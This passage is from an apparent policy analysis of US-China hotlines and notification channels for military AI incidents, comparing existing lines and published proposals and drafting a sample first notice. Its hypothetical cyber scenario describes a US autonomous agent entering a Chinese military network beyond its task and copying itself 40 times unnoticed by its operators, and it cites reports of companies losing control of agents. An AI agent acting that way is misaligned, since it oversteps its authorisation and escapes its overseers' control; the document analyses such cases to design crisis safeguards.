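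The DTL's crisis annex is broad enough to cover this call. The 2015 rules on air encounters cover this kind of flying, if a drone counts as a military aircraft, but they mainly help establish afterwards who was at fault. The AI incident channel might also apply. Before the September summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, drawing on Reuters, reported that the proposed system could include telling the other side when an autonomous system did something easily mistaken for an attack. The drone's behavior fits that description exactly, but the passages the two governments later published mention only "incidents".

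Within an hour, an honest Chinese general could say that the drone was his and that its controllers had lost contact with it. To say that nobody had ordered the turn, he would have to check with the drone unit, its base and his own headquarters, which might take several hours. Engineers would probably need days to find the cause.

He would have no reason to mention the destroyers or the radar, because he does not know that American software has linked them to the drone. A sincere call could therefore leave two of the three facts behind the warning unexplained. The American on the line could ask about them, but he might well decide not to, because his questions would show the Chinese what US sensors follow and what the software treats as signs of an attack.

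The drone's records show an instruction to follow the aircraft at a distance of zero, which an American investigator would naturally take for an order to ram it. To prove that the zero was a mistake, China would also have to hand over the earlier settings, which would reveal how its drones shadow American aircraft.

Grounding the drones would be more convincing and would reveal less. If every drone of that type landed within the hour and stayed on the ground for two days, American radar operators could see it. Suppose again that an innocent government would take such a step 90% of the time and a guilty one 30%. An American who had put the chance of an attack at 50% would then lower it to 25%. That may be enough for someone at the headquarters to ask which facts had set off the alarm and find that one of them was a routine exercise.

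Without such a prompt, people may follow the software. An article on the website China-US Focus warns that the speed of AI-assisted operations could "seduce" commanders and, if crisis communication fails, quickly turn an isolated incident into a military confrontation.

### An agent in a Chinese military network

In the other case, a US military unit is using an autonomous cyber agent to map servers that a criminal group rents in South-East Asia. The unit has told the agent to follow connections and record what it finds. On one server, the agent finds a password that opens part of the Chinese military's supply network. No one has told the agent to enter that network or listed the network as forbidden.

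By the third day the agent has made 40 copies of itself. Two are on a machine that also relays messages for a missile brigade. They read files and damage nothing. That day, Chinese technicians find 12 copies, including those two. Their commanders give themselves 24 hours to decide whether to move the brigade to backup communications and whether to break into an American network in return.

The American unit checks the agent's records once a week, so it will not notice until the seventh day. It may take even longer. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that AI companies that lost control of agents in 2026 often disclosed it weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how one government would assure the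 other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents reached sensitive infrastructure in either country.

The Chinese may not want to call, because asking about the agent would reveal that they had found it and roughly where. Their technicians would rather keep watching it. Calling would also mean admitting that the agent had got in using a password from a criminal's server. Moving the brigade to its backup system is risky too, since American analysts might notice the change and wonder what the brigade was preparing for.

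Suppose they do call on the third day. An American official asks the cyber units, they tell him that nobody has an operation against that network, and he tells the Chinese so. He believes this, but it is false. Four days later the unit reads its records, and he has to retract his denial.

Experts cited in The Straits Times suggest that a hotline could let a government say that an AI operation was "accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation". On the third day, the official can truthfully say only that it is "still under investigation". On the seventh he can add "unauthorised", but he has to qualify it, because the unit did authorise the agent to enter other people's servers. He could not credibly claim that the United States never spies on Chinese military networks.

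### Which office would deal with the agent

The rules for ships and aircraft do not apply to the agent, and the cybercrime hotline is only for criminal cases. The DTL would be usable if the Chinese defence ministry chose to treat the intrusion as a military crisis.

The AI incident channel is the closest fit, but whether it applies depends largely on how the two governments define an incident. Karson and Koh, who proposed such a channel before the summit, define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. A program that only reads files does not meet that definition, even on a machine that serves a missile brigade.

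Under the proposal, "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" would also go through other mechanisms. An American military program inside a Chinese military network would look like such an incident to the Chinese. Officials would have to agree that the intrusion was an accident before they could use the channel, but they would need the channel to explain that it was an accident. The proposal is not the agreed text, but whoever drafts the real rules will face the same difficulty.

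It is also hard to say who would handle the case. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, according to The Straits Times. The commerce ministry has reported on the AI talks, and the armed forces own the network. In Washington, the Treasury secretary manages AI relations with China, but national security policy on AI is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

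Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and vice-chair of Trump's AI task force, is one possible link on the American side. In November the task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to IBTimes UK. That discussion concerned companies, and nothing published makes Michael or anyone else responsible for telling the Treasury about a military agent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up.

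### Stopping the agent as proof

On the seventh day the Americans could announce that every copy of the agent would stop at two o'clock, Beijing time. If the 12 copies that the Chinese were watching all stopped at that minute, it would show more clearly than an explanation could that the caller controlled the agent.

That is useful evidence, but it also shows that the agent obeyed American commands, which makes it harder to believe that it had strayed. A stop command is different from an order to enter the network, but a Chinese officer might not accept the distinction. If his technicians then found a 41st copy still running, he could not tell whether the Americans had lied or miscounted.

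A complete list of the copies would help the Chinese remove them, but it would also reveal how far the agent had got. A description of the program would let Chinese technicians look for it elsewhere, including in networks where the Americans had put it on purpose. The Center for Strategic and International Studies paper *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* argues that the two governments can cooperate on AI without sharing source code or classified data. That is plausible for the testing rules it proposes, but in this incident the most convincing evidence is classified.

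Chinese officials would also start out suspicious. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. His subordinates are unlikely to assume that an American AI agent on a missile brigade's relay machine got there by using a criminal's password.

### The channels against the five tests

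The table sets the channels that could carry a message about either incident against the five tests for a channel.

| Channel | Covers the event? | Speed | People | Terms and proof | Political disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents' line | Drone and agent: yes | About a week in 1999 | Full authority, no engineers | None agreed | Jiang took no call for days in 1999 |
| Defense Telephone Link | Drone: yes. Agent: if both call it a military crisis | 24 hours for a reply; four days in 2020 | Senior officers, or anyone both sides accept | Aims to explain intent; nothing on software | China refused a call in 2023 |
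| Theatre commanders' calls | Drone: yes. Agent: doubtful | No published time | Control the forces nearby | None known for AI | China cancelled a call in 2022 |
| Maritime agreement | Drone: afterwards. Agent: no | No deadline for a special meeting | Officers who work at sea | Navigation rules | China cancelled meetings in 2022 |
| Rules of Behavior memorandum | Drone: doubtful. Agent: no | Seconds, if anyone answers the radio | Crews and controllers | Standard signals, none for a software fault | Still in use in 2026 |
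| Crisis communications working group | Could discuss both afterwards | Four meetings since 2020 | Defence officials | Could draft terms | Meets when relations allow |
| AI incident channel | Drone: doubtful. Agent: probably | None published | None named | "Incident" undefined | Untested, and tied to the trade talks |

The presidents' line has the broadest coverage, and the radio is in principle the fastest channel. No channel has agreed terms for a machine fault or an agreed way to prove one. The new channel could provide the terms once it has rules, but Lonergan points out that the September agreement has no verification mechanism, so the problem of proof would remain.

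### Gaps that human error would also expose

Replacing the machines in both incidents with people can show which of these weaknesses AI causes. A Chinese pilot would misjudge a pass and hit the patrol aircraft, and an American hacker would use the password to enter the supply network out of curiosity.

Replies would be just as slow, because Chinese officers would still wait for the top leadership and the DTL would still allow 24 hours for a reply. China could also still suspend communication for political reasons. If the collision happened in a week like that of Pelosi's visit, American calls might go unanswered whoever had been flying.

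The lack of an agreed trigger matters little for the collision, since a lost aircraft clearly calls for a conversation, but it matters a great deal for the agent, which has done no damage. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the line, as did Kahn (2026) in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*.

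Technical staff matter in both cases, chiefly because the other side will immediately ask whether the incident will happen again. After a pilot's mistake, a general can take the pilot off duty and say so, but after a software fault he needs to know how many drones received Monday's update. If 60 did, including the one that crashed, another 59 could do the same, and only an engineer can tell him whether the blank setting affects all of them.

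A curious hacker could also tell his superiors roughly which machines he had entered and why. The agent may have left a better list of machines but no recognisable reason for entering them. This is a difference of degree, since the United States took 41 days to explain the Belgrade embassy bombing. But officials knew from the start in 1999 that the bombs were American, while the American official in the cyber case does not know that the agent belongs to his own side.

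Shared terms would matter less if a person were responsible, because both sides know what it means for a pilot to disobey an order. "Unauthorised" is much vaguer when it describes an AI agent with broad instructions. It could mean that the agent broke a rule, that nobody had written a rule, or that someone approved the task without foreseeing the result. The Chinese side would care a lot about which of these the caller meant.

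Reluctance to reveal how a system works is only partly an AI problem, as armed forces also keep their pilots' tactics and their hackers' methods secret. But China would give away more by disclosing the drone's settings than by sharing a pilot's testimony, because the settings describe how every drone of that type behaves, while the testimony mostly concerns one flight.

### The case that existing lines are enough

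A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no need for a new instrument. The presidents can discuss anything on their line, and the DTL is open to any official whom both sides accept, so a general could already bring an engineer to a call. If a message about a faulty drone failed to get through, it would probably be because nobody answered the call.

This argument has considerable historical support. Freeman and McFarland write that Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, and that the US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. It was a general-purpose line, as is the one between Washington and Beijing. Even with that line, the US and Chinese presidents did not speak for days in 1999. In 2020 the DTL carried a useful message because both sides wanted to talk.

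US and Chinese officials began regular talks even in the 1950s, when their governments did not recognise each other and, by some counts, President Dwight Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear attack eight times. The talks continued quietly until 1971. Freeman and McFarland say the meetings may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but that people credit them with reducing the risk of war at several points.

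Adding lines since then has not produced reliable answers. At the 19th round of the Defense Policy Coordination Talks in December 2025, the American official Alvaro Smith told Major General Ye Jiang that Washington wanted a wider range of military communications, according to the *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). A sceptic would reply that Washington had several lines in August 2022, and that a separate one for AI would have given Beijing one more to suspend.

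A special line could also do harm, because officials might spend the first hours arguing over whether a collision was an AI incident or a military one. They could use a general line without settling that question. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) instead emphasizes the need for "a habit of talking".

To test the sceptic's argument, suppose that the problem it raises is solved, and that both governments answer every call within an hour and tell the truth as far as they know it.

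In the drone case, that means a Chinese general has told the Americans by ten past three in Beijing that the drone was his, that its controllers had lost contact with it and that he is grounding the rest. Washington then has almost 11 hours to watch the drones land and to ask about the destroyers. The general still cannot explain the fault, and his engineers would prefer not to hand over the settings, but the Americans can postpone a strike without the explanation or the settings. The existing lines would be enough if people used them, though having an engineer on the call would help.

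*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, takes a similar view of such cases. It recommends that the two governments adapt the maritime agreement, the policy talks and the DTL to military AI "in the physical world". For other incidents, it proposes a new standing dialogue that includes military and civilian cybersecurity officials.

The cyber case supports the sceptic much less. For the first three days nobody calls, because the Chinese have not found the agent and the Americans do not know that it has strayed. On the third day an American official replies promptly and in good faith, but the denial is false. It reaches the Chinese commanders well within their 24 hours and makes the situation worse, because they are looking at an American program while the Americans tell them there is none.

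The official needs a way to find out within hours where his own side's agents have been, and both sides need to agree beforehand that "we are still checking" is an acceptable answer. A new telephone would not meet either need. Such an agreement might also make officers more willing to pick up the telephone, though the sceptic treats their willingness as a separate matter.

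## Proposals for covering AI signals and the objections to them

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other immediately "in the event of detection by missile warning systems of ...". They must also report signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Both duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries.

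No published US–China agreement has a clause like this. Such a clause would suit AI signals because the duty begins with an alarm on the sender's side, before anyone knows whether the alarm is real. The department's introduction to the text lists the causes that worried the negotiators, including technical malfunction, misinterpreted incidents and unauthorised action, any of which an AI system could produce.

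Under article 2, if an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident might set off a nuclear weapon, the weapon's owner must tell the other side and immediately try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, article 5 requires both sides to act in ways that make misinterpretation less likely, and allows either to ask for information.

The agreement leaves each side to judge whether an event is dangerous enough to report. Each side also has a reason not to report unidentified objects on its radar, because the rival may have launched them and would learn from the notice that the radar had seen them.

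In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, 1987) moved only part of the 1971 system to the centres, which carry the advance notices of missile launches that article 4 of the 1971 agreement requires. Alarms from warning systems are not on the centres' list, so they still belong on the leaders' hotline, which the 1971 agreement names as the main route for urgent messages. The negotiators did not intend the centres to manage crises, but either side may send extra messages through them as a show of goodwill.

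*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the system runs. Staff at the American centre are on duty around the clock, translate incoming messages at once and pass them to the agencies concerned. They test the line every two hours with a person at the other end. Negotiators agree on the format of each notice beforehand, so senior officials don't have to approve every message. The line stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the two sides continued to exchange hundreds of notices about their nuclear forces.

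On 11 September 2001 the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, used the centre for a message that no treaty required. American forces had gone on high alert after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Armitage's message gave the new alert level, mentioned the emergency and included the sentence "This is not directed at Russia", which ruled out the one interpretation that could have been dangerous. It explained almost nothing else. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence on whether the centres have prevented a nuclear crisis, but this episode at least shows that a very short message can be enough to rule out a dangerous misreading.

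### What the proposals would do

In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre propose an international autonomous incidents agreement, based partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how uncrewed craft behave when they meet another country's forces. States would also share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries could question each other about a craft's behaviour, possibly in real time over a hotline. The idea has had some support in China, where Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called in February 2020 for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

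The paper argues that the best rules are ones that a state would harm itself by breaking. If every country announced that its autonomous craft would fire only when fired upon, each would have a reason not to shoot first. That might prevent an exchange of fire, but it would not cover a boat that turns towards a frigate or a drone that flies into a patrol aircraft, since neither fires a shot. A rule setting a minimum distance would be more useful in such cases.

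The CNAS paper also considers marking craft to show how autonomous they are and banning autonomous craft from some areas. A foreign captain could easily misread a marking, since operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. A ban would be most useful in disputed waters, where either government might see it as a concession on its territorial claims.

Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, who both take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published their proposals in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times, Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline on which one government could explain an unusual AI operation before the other treated it as deliberate. He also wants to bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, to protect infrastructure such as energy,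 finance and health care, and to have the two governments share a definition of "meaningful human control".

Sisson proposes that only a human be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications, or on strategically important infrastructure. This rule would not require a telephone link. It would be clear for attacks, but the American agent on the Chinese missile brigade's relay machine only copied itself and read files, and its unit could argue that this was not an attack. A rule that also covered unauthorised entry would cover that case, but it would be harder to agree on because both countries spy on each other.

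The other two detailed proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Karson Elmgren co-wrote both, one with Sarah Godek and the other with Clarissa Koh.

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue, modelled on the 1998 maritime agreement, in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity staff. They argue that such dialogues survive if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit. China has skipped or cancelled maritime meetings more than once, but the two militaries were still holding them 28 years after signing the agreement.

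Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel for urgent notices about malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models, misuse by non-state actors and unintended cross-border effects. Messages would contain technical facts and leave out intelligence and the question of blame. The two governments would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep staff familiar with the channel.

A three-tier framework would determine when and how each side uses the channel. It draws on the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Tiers could make it easier to set a threshold, because a near miss could be reported in a routine exchange without an urgent alert. Karson and Koh want the channel to be faster than diplomatic cables or the Defense Telephone Link (DTL), but do not give a time limit.

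A text line could be a simpler solution. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest a network of risk reduction centres for the five recognised nuclear powers, including China. The system would immediately flag a special notice for crises. Through its CATALINK project, the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, campaigns for a secure communications system that nuclear-armed states could share.

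Text might suit the Chinese system better than a telephone, because whoever answers a call has to speak for the government. The recipient of a text only has to confirm that it has arrived, which a junior officer could do under standing orders. Under the 1987 agreement, the centres' operators could already coordinate sending and receiving by typing short messages to each other over the link that carried the faxes.

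Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Mishra (2024, in *China*) that Beijing prefers private, bilateral channels for serious messages and uses multilateral forums for publicity. A text line between the two capitals therefore has better prospects than a shared network.

| Proposal | Trigger | Host | Message | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement (CNAS) | Uncrewed craft meet foreign forces | Armed forces | Deployments; questions about behaviour | In advance; possibly a real-time hotline |
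| Military AI hotline (Jiang) | An AI operation that looks like an attack | Armed forces | Whether anyone intended it, if known | Before the other side retaliates |
| Human authority over cyberattacks (Sisson) | A decision to attack nuclear command or key infrastructure | Each side's own commanders | None | Applies before the attack |
| Incident dialogue (Godek and Elmgren) | Regular meetings | Coordinating group and subgroups | Definitions, routine information, reviews | Slow |
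| Notification channel (Karson and Koh) | An AI incident that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Civilian agencies | Technical facts | Faster than the DTL; no figure |
| Text line (Gottemoeller and Zhukov) | Any agreed notice, or a crisis | Staffed national centres | Set formats | Almost immediate receipt |

### Civilian or military hosts

The proposals differ most over who should run the line. Jiang wants a military line, while Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political shocks may be especially likely to disrupt military contacts. On the American side, they suggest the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with the large AI companies. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. They expect this regulator to get a notice to technical staff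 without first sending it up the political chain.

The events of August 2022 give the civilian option only limited support. After Pelosi's visit, China suspended civilian cooperation as well as military talks, and it might well have suspended a civilian AI channel too.

A civilian host also has to pass the message to the armed forces, and that step can fail. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they would launch a research rocket. For reasons that remain unknown, the notice never reached the defence ministry, and Russia's early-warning system detected the launch. President Boris Yeltsin put his strategic forces on high alert and, for several minutes, considered activating the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have reached the right people if it had gone through the Russian risk reduction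 centre, which is inside the defence ministry.

The two IAPS papers are closer to Jiang's position than the argument over hosts suggests. Godek and Elmgren would use the existing defence channels for physical military incidents, including the drone collision. A commercial agent's intrusion into a hospital would be reported through the civilian channel. The case of the American military's cyber agent fits neither channel well, because the agent damaged nothing physical and the Chinese would see its actions as a hostile state operation. Karson and Koh want such operations handled elsewhere.

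The two ends of an AI line do not have to be in the same kind of ministry. The American risk reduction centre is in the State Department, and its Russian counterpart is in the defence ministry. Karson and Koh note that the American centre's deputy director is a serving officer, traditionally from the Air Force. Diplomats could likewise run an AI line, with an officer on every shift who knows whom to call.

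In China, the choice of host may matter less than it seems. Zhao told Mishra that a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, reportedly receives messages on the defence hotlines and decides which military body gets them. If so, a standing order for that office to copy every AI notice to both the foreign ministry and the Joint Staff Department would guard against the Norwegian failure, whichever ministry was the official host.

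### A sample first notice

The notice below is an example written for the invented drone collision south of Hainan. The Chinese military would send it an hour after the drone hit the American patrol aircraft.

> *Illustration: first notice of an incident involving an uncrewed aircraft*
>
> 1. Sent on Tuesday at 15:10 Beijing time. Later notices may correct this one.
> 2. At 14:10 we lost contact with one of our uncrewed aircraft south of Hainan. It may have hit a US military aircraft.
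> 3. We do not yet know the cause. We are checking whether anyone ordered the aircraft's last movements.
> 4. We cannot rule out that other aircraft of this type will behave in the same way. All of them will land by 16:10 today and stay on the ground until at least 16:10 on Thursday.
> 5. Ships and coastal radars in the area are preparing for a naval exercise that we planned before today.
> 6. Our ships can help to search for survivors. Tell us if you want them to stay away.
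> 7. We will send another notice by 18:10, even if we have nothing new. Please confirm that you have received this one.

The third line leaves out the word "accident", which the sender cannot yet justify. If the form allows "not yet known" as a complete answer, the sender is also less likely to issue a false denial like the one in the cyber case.

The fifth line accounts for the destroyers and the radar that triggered the American software's warning. If the agreed form always asks about other military activity nearby, the Chinese side will explain the ships and the radar without either side revealing what triggered the warning.

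Only the fourth line gives the Americans much they can soon check themselves. The notice leaves out Monday's software update and the distance setting because nobody has yet connected them with the crash.

Beijing would probably want a senior officer to approve lines two and four. If that took too long, a duty officer could send a shorter version within minutes, giving only the time, the place and a statement that contact had been lost. This would show the Americans that China was willing to communicate, though it would not rule out an attack.

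### If nobody in Beijing answers

China has refused calls when it was angry, and a new line would not change its reasons for refusing. Michael Green, an American specialist on Asia, told The Christian Science Monitor that the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous". Founders Pledge, which advises charitable donors, thinks additional hotlines would probably add little value and wants better research on whether hotlines work at all.

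A notice like the one above depends less on China's willingness to talk. If the faulty machine is Chinese, China sends the notice and has a strong interest in preventing an American strike. The Jamestown Foundation finds that Beijing sees some benefits in military hotlines, including a reputation as a responsible power and more control over how others interpret events. Being the first to report a collision would serve both aims. If the machine is American, a Chinese officer only has to confirm receipt.

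China has some practice with this kind of message. The American military can send satellite collision warnings to its Chinese counterparts without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy. China and Russia have also agreed to notify each other of missile launches. But satellite warnings don't involve an accusation, and Russia is a friendly country. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages without constant supervision from above.

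A message can also be received without changing what the recipient does. In 2016 a Chinese ship acknowledged American radio messages about the underwater glider and then sailed away with it. Founders Pledge's doubts are a good reason to try a standard notice on existing lines before building a new line.

Some analysts told The Washington Times (2020) that a hotline could do harm, because American officials might waste the first minutes of an attack trying to reach Chinese officers who had no intention of responding. The newspaper also reported growing evidence that the Chinese or Russian military could deceive American officials during a hotline call. A text message takes less of a commander's time than a call, and he can put his forces on alert while he waits for a reply. The 1987 centres encrypted their messages with keys that each government delivered through its embassy, which makes forgery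 by an outsider difficult but does not stop the other government from lying.

### When "the AI did it" becomes an excuse

A government could order a collision and then falsely send the notice printed above. The 1971 agreement suggests a partial answer, because it pairs the duty to notify with a duty to make the weapon harmless. If a notice counted only when the sender also grounded the drones, an attacker who sent a false one would lose the use of them for two days. The two governments could also agree that a notice does not reduce the sender's responsibility for the damage, so that blaming software would bring no legal advantage.

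Repeated excuses would become less believable. One software fault near a disputed reef is plausible, but after three in a year the other side would suspect a policy. The incident reviews that Godek and Elmgren propose would give officials a regular occasion to voice that suspicion.

However, a government that wanted to frighten off American patrols might need only one collision, and might accept two days without drones in exchange. CNAS describes a similar failure in the First World War, when submarines had to surface and expose themselves to follow the old rules on attacking ships. Governments abandoned the rules because the advantage of ignoring them was too great. An AI notice is likewise most believable when the sender gained nothing from the incident.

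### What a notice gives away

Armed forces will ask what a rival can learn from their notices. The sample notice does not mention software, but when all the drones land within an hour, American radar operators can count them and see where they are based, though they may already know much of this. The loss of secrecy is greater for a warning system, because a notice modelled on article 3 of the 1971 agreement would show what its sensors can detect.

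A sender can reveal less by describing only what its forces are doing. After a false alarm, the Pentagon could write that it had raised its alert level because of a warning it no longer believed, and was now lowering the level. It would not need to name the sensor or the software, just as Armitage did not explain the emergency in 2001. This is harder with cyber incidents, since even naming the affected network would show the other side where an agent has been.

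In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao proposed detailed logs of AI errors. These would be better evidence than a short notice but would also reveal far more, so they suit a later investigation better than the first hour.

Sharing safety methods has another drawback. CNAS suggests that militaries publish how they test AI systems without giving the results for particular weapons, as the United States already does with its legal reviews of weapons. A rival that learned to test better would have fewer accidents but also more effective weapons. Each government would have to decide whether it worried more about reliable enemy drones or unreliable ones.

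### Promises that nobody can check

An observer cannot tell from a drone's flight whether a person is controlling it. CNAS therefore recommends rules about outward behaviour, which other countries can see even though they cannot inspect the code. The United States can use radar to check a promise that Chinese drones will stay 10 km from crewed aircraft, but not a promise of "meaningful human control", however carefully Jiang and his American colleagues define the phrase.

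Sisson's rule on cyberattacks is even harder to verify, because the victim sees an intrusion but not the order behind it. CNAS argues that cheating on a similar promise, to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, would do little harm, because most states would sign only if they already worked that way. That argument is less reassuring for cyber operations, where a military may be tempted to let software act because it is faster.

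Zhao sees a different value in such promises. He told Mishra in June 2024 that Chinese leaders were more likely to accept a general principle first, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and that doing so could encourage their officials to discuss the details. Biden and Xi endorsed that principle five months later. Two years on, no published procedure had followed. But the AI talks had lapsed for much of that time, so his theory has not been tested fairly.

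A promise of human control could make an accident look deliberate, and the 1971 agreement also suggests a way to prevent this. In its first article, each side agreed to maintain its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The second article set out what each side had to do if an accident happened anyway. A US–China promise of human control could likewise require each side to tell the other when that control had failed.
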